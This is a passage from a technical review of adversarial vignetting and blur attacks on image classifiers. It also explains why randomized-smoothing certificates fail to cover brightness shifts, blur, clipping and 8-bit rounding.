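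The *radial-isotropic* version of the attack tunes only the four numbers $f$, $\alpha$, $\tau$ and $\chi$. To see how it works, write $s=1/f$ and leave out the tilt. If $\hat{x}$ is the darkened picture, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial s}=-\sum_i\frac{\partial J}{\partial\hat{x}_i}\,x_i\,G_i\,\frac{4sR_i^2}{(1+s^2R_i^2)^3}.$$

The sum combines the network's sensitivity to every pixel into one number. When darkening one pixel helps the attack and darkening another hinders it, the two terms partly cancel, which probably explains much of this version's weakness.

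The sum is also zero at $s=0$, so a search that began with no vignette would never change $f$. Tian and colleagues start at $s=1$ with the other parameters at 0, so the picture already has a vignette before the first step. Each step changes $s$ and $\alpha$ by 0.0125 and the angles by 0.01 radians, in whichever direction increases the objective. The search stops after 40 steps or as soon as the label changes. Extra terms in the objective reward a long focal length and a small $\alpha$, which keep the vignette mild.

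The *radial-anisotropic* version gives every pixel its own value of $G$. A closed curve around the centre divides the picture. Inside it, a penalty holds $G$ close to the lens formula $G_0=1-\alpha R$, and outside it $G$ is free. Tian and colleagues find the curve by level-set optimization, which treats $G$ as a landscape with one height per pixel and takes the curve to be the contour line at height $z$. When a gradient step changes the heights, the contour moves with them and can split or merge without separate bookkeeping. The full objective is

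$$J-\lambda_g\left\|(G-G_0)\odot H(G)\right\|_2^2+\lambda_f|f|-\lambda_\alpha|\alpha|,$$

where $H(G)$ is 1 inside the curve and 0 outside.

The penalty's effect depends on $z$, which Tian and colleagues set to 1. As printed, the formula then penalizes only pixels where $G$ exceeds 1, and there are none at the start. It therefore discourages brightening but not darkening, though the actual program may differ. The formula also has no term that keeps neighbouring pixels alike.

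The attack runs on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and DEV, the ImageNet-style development set of a 2017 competition on adversarial examples. The table gives the attack's success rates in per cent against four networks.

| Pictures | Version | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B0 | DenseNet121 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEV | isotropic | 9.4 | 15.0 | 13.1 | 20.7 |
| DEV | anisotropic | 96.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
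| CIFAR-10 | isotropic | 6.2 | 9.5 | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | anisotropic | 36.0 | 74.2 | 45.8 | 84.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | isotropic | 21.6 | 25.5 | 22.2 | 33.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet | anisotropic | 69.4 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 96.9 |

The isotropic rates are the relevant ones for real lenses, and they are low. Either these networks tolerate most lens-like vignettes of this strength, or the gradient search missed vignettes that would have fooled them. A grid search would show which explanation is right, but Tian and colleagues do not report one. Searching over $f$ and $\alpha$ alone, with 20 values each, would need only 400 trials per picture.

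An attacker who can't see inside the target network can build the altered picture on another network and hope that it transfers. On DEV, according to the paper's results table, anisotropic pictures built on ResNet50 fooled EfficientNet, DenseNet and MobileNet 20.3%, 21.6% and 24.0% of the time. (The running text gives 37% to 41% for the same experiment, so at least one set of figures is wrong.) Isotropic pictures succeeded 3% to 4% of the time. Tian and colleagues describe their transfer rates as higher than those of other attacks in most cases, and the table supports this on CIFAR-10. But on DEV, cAdv, an attack that recolours the picture, did better, at 28% to 34%.

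They measured image quality with BRISQUE and NIQE, two automatic scores that need no original for comparison and are lower for more natural pictures. The results are largely inconclusive. Among DEV pictures built on ResNet50, the anisotropic attack had the worst BRISQUE score of the seven attacks compared, 21.3, while an ordinary noise attack had the best NIQE score. On Tiny ImageNet, the free-form vignettes had a better BRISQUE score than the lens-like ones, 29.3 against 34.1, which suggests that these scores do not measure how closely a vignette resembles the effect of a lens.

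Correcting the brightness afterwards recovered little of the lost accuracy. With ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, the anisotropic attack cut accuracy from 66.1% to 19.7%, and Zero-DCE, a program that brightens dark photographs, raised it to 29.4%. Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack withstands correction. It may also be that much of the damage did not come from a smooth vignette, so evening out the light could not remove it.

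### Motion blur chosen to mislead

*Watch out! Motion is Blurring the Vision of Your Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) presents a similar pair of attacks based on blur. In the free version, every pixel has its own kernel, whose weights add up to 1 and are largest at the pixel itself. The restrained version, ABBA, uses a separate program to find the main object, then moves the object and the background along straight lines. It averages the shifted copies using one set of weights for the object and another for the background, and tunes the weights and movements together by gradient search.

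Against Inception-v3, the unrestrained version succeeded on 89.2% of pictures and ABBA on 65.6%. Gaussian blur at one fixed setting succeeded on 34.7%, so the search nearly doubled the success rate even with the restraint.

Guo and colleagues then checked whether a moving camera could reproduce the effect. Since steady motion gives equal weights, they fixed the weights, made object and background move together, and kept only the direction and distance that the search had found. In a driving simulator, they moved a virtual camera in that direction and over that distance past 70 parked cars, all of which the network had recognized in sharp pictures. The blurred pictures fooled Inception-v3 85.3% of the time, against 97.6% for the pictures that the attack had computed directly. The gap was much wider on three other networks, which the computed pictures fooled 83% to 90% of the time and the camera's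 blur only 10% to 15%. The attack apparently transferred between networks mostly through details that a moving camera does not reproduce. Outside the simulator, the researchers fooled the network with one phone picture of a cup.

Most later attacks restrict the changes to a picture even less. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) trains a program to choose small patches of a picture and apply a brightness or blur filter to each. Against ResNet-50 on ImageNet it always succeeded, after an average of 266 queries for brightness and 201 for blur. *NAPPure* (2025) tests a defence against a blur attack that starts from a uniform 15-by-15 kernel and changes each weight by up to 0.025. Each weight starts at 1/225, or about 0.0044, so it can grow more than sixfold. The stated limit also allows negative weights, which can make the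 kernel sharpen a picture instead of blurring it.

### How natural the attacks are

The argument for these attacks is that they use effects a camera really produces, as Guo and colleagues argue for motion blur. An attacker may be able to cause motion blur from a distance. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a demonstration in which sound disturbed a camera's stabilizer and blurred the picture.

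The success rates, however, come largely from the freedom that a camera lacks.

| Attack | Numbers the search may choose | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic vignette | 4 | 9.4% |
| Anisotropic vignette | 4, plus one per pixel | 96.8% |
| Fixed Gaussian blur | none | 34.7% |
| ABBA | about 30 | 65.6% |
| Free blur kernels | up to 15 per pixel | 89.2% |

The vignetting rows are for ResNet50 and the blur rows are for Inception-v3. All the rows use images from the same competition, but because the models differ, results can be compared only within each group.

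*Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) uses the cosine-fourth law for both natural and optical vignetting, so the darkening is a smooth function of the angle from the lens axis. The anisotropic attack can change each pixel's factor independently by up to 0.5, in 40 steps of 0.0125, whereas the pixel-noise attack in *NAPPure* may change a pixel by at most 4/255, or 0.016. Most searches stop well short of 0.5 because they end once the label changes, but the method is still closer to multiplicative pixel noise than to any effect of a lens. Guo and colleagues similarly describe the output of the free version of their blur attack as unnatural and similar to additive noise.

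*Non-Uniform Illumination Attack for Fooling Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) adds one of 12 fixed patterns of light and shade to a picture, such as a glow that fades from left to right, and varies only the pattern's strength, in steps from −2.2 to 2.2. This gives 276 combinations, few enough to try all of them on every picture.

A small number of parameters does not guarantee a natural picture either. The hue and saturation attack chooses only two numbers, but the hue can go all the way round the colour wheel, so a frog can come out purple. Hosseini and Poovendran argue that the label should stay the same because people recognize objects mainly by shape. Even if the label stays the same, the picture may look unnatural. To test whether such pictures look real to people, *SCOOTER* (2025) recruits online participants, screened for colour blindness, to evaluate this and other colour-based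 attacks.

### When a search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search does not prove that a classifier is robust. The isotropic attack failed on about nine in ten DEV pictures with ResNet50, but it tried only the vignettes along one path of at most 40 steps. Pei and colleagues compared two small networks whose training sets differed by a single example. Within 1,000 steps, their program found no picture that the two networks classified differently, but such a picture may still exist.

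If 299 settings drawn independently at random all leave the label unchanged, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of the settings in the range would change it. But the worst setting may be in that 1%, and an attacker needs only one setting that changes the label. A grid search can rule out failures between the tried settings only with a bound on how much the network's outputs can change between one grid point and the next.

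## Why the 2019 guarantees against pixel noise do not cover these changes

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a bound on how much an image's pixels can change, measured by ℓ2 distance, before a classifier's label changes. Their method works for networks of any size. Brightness shifts also change the pixels, so the bound applies to them, but it covers only shifts far too small to see.

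### The Gaussian smoothing theorem

Start with any classifier $h$, the base classifier. Randomized smoothing adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value many times over and takes the label that $h$ returns most often. The resulting smoothed classifier is

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(h(x+\eta)=c\big),\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I),$$

where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise, not the width of a blur.

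Suppose $h$ gives the label A to at least a fraction $p_A$ of the noisy copies, and gives no other label to more than a fraction $p_B$. Then $g(x+\delta)$ is A for every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_2<R$, where

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, if $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is about 2.33 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is about −2.33, so the radius is 0.58.

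The proof compares two clouds of noisy pictures, one centred on $x$ and the other on $x+\delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap so heavily that the votes in one cannot differ much from the votes in the other. To find out how much they can differ, Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that starts with a share $p_A$ for label A and loses the most votes on the way to $x+\delta$. An argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on the best way to tell two distributions apart, shows that this worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Its share for A falls to

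$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share can rise to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+\|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. The two shares become equal exactly when $\|\delta\|_2=R$.

The method scales because the argument does not depend on what is inside $h$. Competing methods at the time had to track the perturbation through the network layer by layer or bound the whole network's sensitivity, and none of them worked on full-size ImageNet images.

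A second theorem shows that no larger radius than $R$ can be guaranteed from the same information. If $p_A+p_B\le1$, then for any $\delta$ longer than $R$, some base classifier has the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ but its smoothed version changes its label at $x+\delta$. When $\delta$ is a uniform brightness shift, this worst-case classifier adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. A trained photograph classifier is presumably nothing like this, but we can't rule it out from the vote counts alone.

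### The ImageNet result

Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to obtain a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. Setting $p_B=1-p_A$ then reduces the formula to $R=\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the bound on $p_A$ is one half or less, the program abstains. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card.

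Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is 0.99993, so $R$ is at most about $3.8\sigma$. A larger radius therefore requires stronger noise, which reduces accuracy.

The base classifier was a ResNet-50 trained on noisy pictures, because a network trained only on clean ones classifies noisy ones poorly. At $\sigma=0.25$ the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of 500 test pictures correctly, and 49% were both labelled correctly and certified for radius 0.5. A radius of 0.5 at that noise level requires $p_A$ to be at least 97.7%, so the network gave the right label to nearly every noisy copy of about half the pictures. This was a strong result for a method that makes no assumptions about the network.

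### The size of a brightness shift

Adding $b$ to each of $d$ pixel values is a change of ℓ2 size

$$\|b\,\mathbf{1}\|_2=|b|\sqrt d .$$

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has $d=150{,}528$, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388. A uniform shift of 0.2, which is plainly visible but not extreme, has size 77.6 if no pixel clips. That is 155 times the radius of 0.5. A radius of 0.5 allows a uniform shift of only 0.0013, about a third of one grey level in an 8-bit file, which is too small for the file to record.

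Certified radii have grown since 2019, mainly through better base classifiers. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a ready-made diffusion model in front of an ordinary classifier to remove the noise, and certified 71% of ImageNet pictures at radius 0.5. *DensePure* (2022) used the same two models with additional voting. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier on the pictures the diffusion model had cleaned worst, and tested it on 100 images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, used a network whose outputs can change no faster than its input, which gives deterministic certificates without random noise.

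| Certified accuracy on ImageNet, % | Radius 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49 | 37 | 19 | 12 |
| *DensePure* | 77.8 | 67.0 | 42.2 | 25.8 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |
| Hu and colleagues | – | 22.4 | – | – |
| Largest uniform shift inside the ball, in grey levels | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Over six years of work, the certified share at radius 3 rose from 12% to 29%, but that radius covers a brightness shift of only two grey levels out of 255. Researchers have not moved to much larger radii either. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) still compares ImageNet methods at radii 1 and 2.

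Could someone simply turn up the noise? With $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, certifying $b=0.2$ would need

$$\sigma=\frac{77.6}{2.33}\approx33$$

on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Pixel values in ImageNet typically differ from the average by only about 0.23. Averaging all 50,176 pixels of one colour channel would bring noise of 33 down to 0.15, which leaves a rough idea of the picture's overall colour and very little else. No network could pick the right one of 1,000 classes from that 99% of the time.

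Choosing better noise would not remove the obstacle. Cohen and colleagues list the standard deviations of ImageNet's red, green and blue values as 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. From these, two unrelated pictures are typically about 124 apart in ℓ2, so the picture halfway between them is 62 from each. Covering $b=0.2$ requires a ball of radius 77.6 around each original, and the halfway picture lies inside both balls. If the originals show a cat and a lorry, no classifier can keep its label throughout both balls, because it would have to label the halfway picture both "cat" and "lorry". Any method that certifies $b=0.2$ by certifying the whole ball, including LipNeXt's deterministic method, must fail on most pairs of ordinary photographs.

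Higher resolution doesn't help. Cohen and colleagues show that doubling a picture's width and height can double the certified radius, because averaging each block of four pixels halves the noise and the same classifier can then tolerate twice the $\sigma$. But doubling the width and height also doubles $\sqrt d$, which doubles the size of a uniform shift, so the largest $b$ inside the ball does not change.

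### Blur and vignetting depend on the picture

Without clipping, a brightness shift has the same ℓ2 size on every picture. The size of a blur depends on how much fine detail there is to remove. For Gaussian blur, apart from effects at the borders, the size is close to

$$\|x*G_\alpha-x\|_2^2=\sum_{\omega}\left(1-e^{-\alpha|\omega|^2/2}\right)^2|\hat x(\omega)|^2,$$

where $\hat x(\omega)$ is the strength of the wave pattern of frequency $\omega$ in the picture (its Fourier coefficient). The factor in brackets is zero for a flat area, small for slow changes across the picture, and close to 1 for the finest stripes, which blur removes almost completely.

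The table gives some sizes for a 224-by-224 colour picture. The blur applies the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) from the five-pixel example along each row, with reflected ends.

| Change | Picture | ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | uniform grey | 0 |
| Blur | one upright edge, 0.2 to 0.8 | 5.5 |
| Blur | one-pixel upright stripes, 0.2 and 0.8 | 116 |
| Circular mask, largest circle that fits | uniform grey of 0.5 | 90 |
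| Circular mask, largest circle that fits | any picture with black corners | 0 |
| Halving every pixel value | typical ImageNet picture | 98 |
| Brightness shift of 0.2 | any picture without clipping | 77.6 |

Even the single edge gives a change eleven times the radius of 0.5. The same blur setting can change one picture by less than the radius and another by two hundred times the radius, so a blur strength can't be converted into a fixed radius. A camera maker who wants a guarantee for pictures out of focus by up to a given amount therefore can't get one from an ℓ2 table.

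### A ball and a curve

The ball of radius 0.5 contains every change smaller than 0.5 in a space of 150,528 dimensions. An attacker can choose which values to change and in which direction, such as one value by nearly half its range or a thousand values by about four grey levels each. Varying $b$, however, only moves $x+b$ along a straight line. Multiplying the pixels by a gain moves the picture along another line, towards or away from black. Increasing a blur moves it along a curve, and varying two parameters together produces a surface. These sets have only one or two dimensions, but they extend far. The brightness line leaves the ball at $b=0.0013$ in either direction and continues for hundreds of times that distance.

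So a guarantee for one set does not imply a guarantee for the other. A classifier could be certified for every pixel change up to 0.5 and still mislabel the picture at $b=0.01$. It could also keep its label at every brightness but mislabel the picture when a few pixels change.

The thinness of the line helps in proving robustness to brightness changes. Brightness lines through two photographs are parallel, and they never meet unless the photographs differ only in brightness. The contradiction about the halfway picture therefore disappears, and a classifier can label every picture on one line "cat" and every picture on the other "lorry". It could, for instance, subtract each picture's average value before classifying it, which cancels any uniform shift that doesn't clip. Blur is harder to handle, because once it has turned the striped row and its reverse into the same grey, no classifier can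 label both correctly.

Li and colleagues likewise conclude that these changes are too large in the usual norms for classical smoothing to certify robustness to them. They therefore add noise to the parameter of the change instead of to the pixels.

### How smoothed classifiers behave on corrupted pictures

Smoothed classifiers might still tolerate brightness changes and blur quite well where the theorem gives no guarantee. In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2022) tested this on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C. They corrupted each picture, then added Gaussian noise and computed the certified radius around the corrupted picture. Their score is the average of these radii, counting misclassified pictures as zero, so a drop can mean more mistakes, narrower vote margins or both.

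The corruptions in ImageNet-C can be grouped by frequency. Noise, pixelation and JPEG compression are high-frequency, since they mostly alter fine detail. The blurs are middle-frequency, and fog, frost, snow, brightness and contrast are low-frequency. A network trained only with Gaussian noise had an average certified radius of 0.600 on clean pictures, 0.385 on the high-frequency group, 0.228 on the middle group and 0.155 on the low-frequency group.

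The appendix to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* gives the figures for each corruption. "Consistency" in the table means an extra training penalty when the network's outputs differ between altered copies of the same picture.

| Average certified radius | CIFAR-10, noise training | ImageNet, noise training | ImageNet, noise and consistency | ImageNet, FourierMix and consistency |
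|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.600 | 0.736 | 0.751 |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.419 | 0.551 | 0.544 |
| Defocus blur | 0.380 | 0.174 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Motion blur | 0.338 | 0.212 | 0.351 | 0.380 |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.041 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that smoothed classifiers are brittle at low frequencies, and their explanation is plausible. Natural pictures are strongest in gradual changes of brightness and have very little fine detail, while Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, so training on this noise mostly teaches a network to ignore fine disturbances. In a direct test that supports their conclusion, they added a single wave pattern of ℓ2 size 4 to CIFAR-10 pictures, one frequency at a time. The average radius stayed below 0.3 for low and middle frequencies but was high for the finest patterns.

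Frequency can't fully explain these results, though, because brightness has the lowest frequency of all the corruptions and still does better than any blur in the table. I suspect the strength of the remaining signal matters more for contrast and fog, which both shrink the differences between pixels while the added noise stays as strong as before. A uniform brightness shift doesn't change those differences. Classifying a picture at a fifth of its contrast under noise $\sigma$, however, is at least as hard as classifying the original under noise $5\sigma$.

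Sun and colleagues anticipate the objection that these corruptions are too difficult, and answer that other robust networks stay accurate on them. But those networks classify the pictures without the added noise.

The proposed remedy, FourierMix, alters the training pictures at all frequencies. It splits a picture into its wave patterns, randomly scales the strength of each, shifts each slightly, reassembles the picture and blends it with a geometrically distorted copy. Compared with plain noise training, adding FourierMix and the consistency penalty raises the average radius over all of ImageNet-C from 0.256 to 0.399. Noise training with the penalty alone already reaches 0.395, so most of the gain comes from the penalty. FourierMix helps mainly with contrast, fog and blur, and slightly lowers the score for brightness.

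It also helps to adjust how much robustness is required of each training picture. Jeong, Kim and Shin (2022) did this in *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* and found that the gains carried over to common corruptions. Recomputing a network's internal averages on the corrupted pictures helps ordinary classifiers, but it did not help the smoothed ones, whose average radius on CIFAR-10-C fell from 0.363 to 0.356.

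Sun and colleagues also built a test set, CIFAR-10-F, from noise patterns centred on frequencies 1 to 16. It leaves out frequency zero, which is the uniform brightness shift.

None of these radii certifies a corruption. For a picture $x$ and a corruption of strength $\theta$, the certificate is

$$g(\phi(x,\theta)+\delta)=g(\phi(x,\theta))\quad\text{for every }\|\delta\|_2<R.$$

A pixel-noise certificate for an image that is already too bright or blurred covers only small pixel changes around that image. It does not guarantee the same prediction for the clean image or for the same scene at another corruption strength, as a certificate against the corruption itself would have to. With the average radius of 0.419 for brightness on ImageNet, the certificate covers about a quarter of a grey level on either side of the tested brightness. Certifying many images at closely spaced strengths could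 cover a whole range, which is a useful fallback for transformations with less convenient algebra. Sun and colleagues treat guarantees for known corruptions as a separate line of work because they were interested in unanticipated corruptions.

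## Where the composition rule fails

To certify a classifier against brightness shifts, Li and colleagues apply many random shifts to the picture and take the most frequent label. If the shifts come from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the label is safe for every shift smaller than the radius $R$ in the formula of Cohen and colleagues, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now the vote shares across the random shifts. When someone has already altered the picture, the program alters it a second time, so the proof needs two applications to equal one:

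$$\phi(\phi(x,\alpha),\beta)=\phi(x,\gamma_\alpha(\beta)).$$

Here $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)$ is the strength of the single change that matches $\alpha$ followed by $\beta$. Li and colleagues call a transformation *resolvable* if it obeys this composition rule and $\gamma_\alpha$ is smooth, nowhere flat and injective (different values of $\beta$ give different results). It is *additive* if the strengths simply add, so that $\gamma_\alpha(\beta)=\alpha+\beta$. Where the rule fails, the *composition error* is the pixel difference between the picture altered twice and the picture altered once with the combined strength.

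In exact arithmetic, the brightness and contrast changes pass this test. Two brightness shifts simply add up. For the combined change $e^k(x+b)$, applying $(k_1,b_1)$ and then $(k_2,b_2)$ gives

$$e^{k_1+k_2}\left(x+b_1+e^{-k_1}b_2\right).$$

When two changes to brightness and contrast are combined, the contrast parameters add, but the first change rescales the second brightness shift. If the first halves the contrast, a later shift of 0.1 counts as 0.2. The transformation is therefore resolvable but not additive, and its certificate needs a separate argument. Gamma correction satisfies the composition rule because $(x^\gamma)^\beta=x^{\gamma\beta}$. Muravev and Petiushko (2021) point out in *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* that the exponents multiply, so their logarithms add.

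The table gives the result for each transformation in exact arithmetic. "Calculated here" marks results worked out from the formulas, not taken from a paper.

| Transformation | Two applications give | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, $x+b$ | $b_1+b_2$ | additive | Li and colleagues |
| Contrast and brightness, $e^k(x+b)$ | $k_1+k_2$, rescaled shift | resolvable | Li and colleagues |
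| Gamma, $x^\gamma$ | $\gamma_1\gamma_2$ | additive in $\log\gamma$ | Muravev and Petiushko |
| Gaussian blur | $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ | additive, $\alpha\ge0$ only | Li and colleagues |
| Box, motion and defocus blur | a kernel of another shape | fails | calculated here |
| Vignette $e^{-a\,g(r)}$ | $a_1+a_2$ | additive | calculated here |
| Cosine-fourth vignette, varying $f$ | an extra $r^4$ term | fails | calculated here |
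| Circular mask | the smaller radius | composes, but not injective | calculated here |

### Clipping

Brightening a pixel at 0.9 by 0.3 clips it to 1.0. Darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7, although the two shifts should cancel and return it to 0.9. When a darkening follows a brightening, each clipped pixel's error is the size of the darkening or the amount by which the pixel overshot 1, whichever is smaller. If a tenth of the values in a 224-by-224 colour picture lose 0.2 each, the composition error is 24.5 in $\ell_2$ (calculated here), which is 49 times the radius of 0.5 at which researchers usually compare pixel-noise certificates.

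Two shifts in the same direction still compose, since for positive $a$ and $b$

$$\min(1,\,\min(1,x+a)+b)=\min(1,\,x+a+b).$$

A certificate against brightening alone would therefore still hold under clipping if the random shifts also only brightened the image. The brightness certificates in *TSS* don't meet this condition because they use Gaussian noise, which darkens the image half the time.

Li and colleagues leave clipping out of their definition, so $x+b$ can rise above 1. They explain in a footnote that this matches most of the methods they compare with. The exception is Semantify-NN, a verifier that encodes the transformation as extra network layers and does clip. Their certificate is correct for the transformation they define, but a saved photograph equals $x+b$ only if the shift pushes no pixel past either end of the scale. If a photograph has one pure black and one pure white pixel,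 any shift causes clipping. The proof does not cover clipped images, though I would guess that clipping usually has little effect on labels, because a network that recognizes a scene with sky at 1.3 will mostly recognize it with sky at 1.0.

Darkening by multiplication avoids most of this trouble. With $k\le0$, $e^kx$ stays between 0 and 1, so no pixel values are clipped before the picture reaches the classifier. The smoothing program will also sample positive values of $k$, which brighten the picture, but it can keep pixel values above 1 in memory. A certificate against underexposure therefore applies to saved photographs better than one against overexposure does.

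### Rounding to 8 bits

Saving a picture with 8 bits per channel moves each value by up to half a grey level, or 1/510. Over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour picture this adds up to at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{150{,}528}}{510}\approx0.76$$

in $\ell_2$. If the rounding errors are spread evenly between minus and plus half a level, the typical size is 0.44 (both calculated here). So one save can use up most or all of a certified radius of 0.5.

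A pure brightness shift does not have this problem. If the original is an 8-bit picture, its values are all whole grey levels, so after a shift they all round by the same amount. The saved picture is then the original shifted by a whole number of levels, and a certificate covers it if its range of brightness shifts includes that number.

Contrast, gamma, vignetting and blur give different rounding errors at different pixels, so the result falls outside the family. The size of the error also depends on what the smoothing program does next. Doubling the contrast doubles the typical error to 0.88, while a Gaussian blur with $\alpha=1$ reduces it to about 0.12 by averaging.

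Muravev and Petiushko measured the error for gamma correction on CIFAR-10 and chose a bound that would hold in 90% of cases. The bound was 0.18 for exponents between 0.86 and 1.15, and 0.22 for exponents between 0.71 and 1.33. A CIFAR-10 picture has only 3,072 values, so a single rounding typically contributes about 0.06. Much of the rest probably arises because the gamma curve is steep near black, where an exponent of 0.71 magnifies an error at the darkest grey level about 3.5 times.

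To cover these errors, they also had to make the base classifier robust to pixel noise, and certified accuracy fell markedly. They attribute the drop to this extra requirement and to having to use fewer gamma samples. The drop shows how much certified accuracy is lost in meeting the requirements of the proof, and is not evidence that rounding itself causes misclassification.

They write that most other work assumes an idealized setting in which converting an image to a file format causes no error. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) is an exception. It certifies rotations and translations with error bounds that include both interpolation and 8-bit rounding. *TSS* defines brightness, contrast and blur without rounding.

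### Gaussian blur on a grid of pixels

The strengths of two Gaussian blurs add exactly for the continuous kernel, but a program works with a finite list of weights. Lindeberg (2023), in *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives*, compares several ways to choose them. One of the measures is the "cascade smoothing error", which compares two blurs of strength $\alpha$ with one of strength $2\alpha$:

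$$\frac{\|T_\alpha*T_\alpha-T_{2\alpha}\|_1}{\|T_{2\alpha}\|_1},$$

where $T_\alpha$ is the list of weights. It is a composition error measured on the kernel instead of the picture.

The obvious way to build a discrete blur kernel is to sample the Gaussian's height at each whole pixel. Lindeberg finds that the error of this sampled kernel is very large up to $\sigma=0.5$, notable below 0.75, and falls rapidly after that. A Fourier calculation for this report gives an error close to $2e^{-\pi^2\sigma^2}$, which is 17% at $\sigma=0.5$, 0.8% at 0.75 and 0.01% at 1. At $\sigma=1$ the error changes a typical ImageNet picture by at most 0.04 in $\ell_2$, about a tenth of the typical rounding error, so the failure matters only for very weak blurs.

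A second method averages the Gaussian over the width of each pixel. It works better at the finest scales, but the averaging is itself a small box blur that adds about 1/12 to the variance. Two blurs add this amount twice while a single blur adds it once, so their strengths differ by about 0.08 however strong the blur is.

There is also a kernel that composes exactly on the grid,

$$T_\alpha(n)=e^{-\alpha}I_n(\alpha),$$

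where $I_n$ is a modified Bessel function. Its variance is exactly $\alpha$, and its strengths add without error. Lindeberg notes one practical obstacle, that PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, had no built-in version of these functions.

All these kernels have infinite tails that a program must cut off. Lindeberg cuts them where they hold about $10^{-8}$ of the weight, but allows that practical programs can cut sooner. Cutting at three standard deviations discards 0.27% of the weight. A window of fixed width is worse, because a Gaussian with a large standard deviation, cut to fit a narrow window, is nearly a box filter.

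Padding at the borders can also break the rule. Under the rule, two passes with the kernel (¼, ½, ¼) should give the same result as one pass with the combined kernel (1, 4, 6, 4, 1)/16. The next table shows values calculated for this report for the first pixel of the row 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8, 0.2.

| Padding | Two passes | One combined pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| End pixel repeated | 0.388 | 0.350 |
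| Black | 0.275 | 0.288 |

Reflection works because a symmetric kernel turns a mirrored image into another mirrored image. With the other two, the second pass fills the area outside the image with values that differ from those the first pass would have produced there.

Sideways shifts of a fixed-size picture are not additive with reflection padding, although Li and colleagues also describe them that way. Moving the row 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 one pixel to the right gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, and moving it back gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, because the 0.3 was lost in the first move. Shifts do compose with wrap-around padding, which brings pixels that leave one side back in on the other.

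### Box, motion and defocus kernels

Applying a three-pixel box blur twice gives the triangular weights (1, 2, 3, 2, 1)/9. Two equal motion streaks along the same line also make a triangle, and two defocus discs make a peak that slopes down from the centre. None of these results is a box, a streak or a disc, so no single blur strength describes them.

Renumbering the strengths cannot make a kernel with limited reach part of an additive family with continuous strengths, by a short argument made here. Suppose a kernel that reaches $R$ pixels from its centre belonged to such a family. It would then equal $n$ identical weaker blurs in a row, for any $n$. Each of them could reach only $R/n$ pixels, so its variance would be at most $(R/n)^2$. Variances add when blurs are combined, so the total would be at most $R^2/n$. This goes to zero as $n$ grows, so the kernel could not blur at all. Strictly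 speaking, the argument also covers a Gaussian with its tails cut off.

*A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026) states the classical result that, among symmetric kernels that keep the same shape at every size, those that compose have Fourier transforms of the form $e^{-t|\omega|^p}$ with $0<p\le2$. Only the Gaussian, $p=2$, has finite variance.

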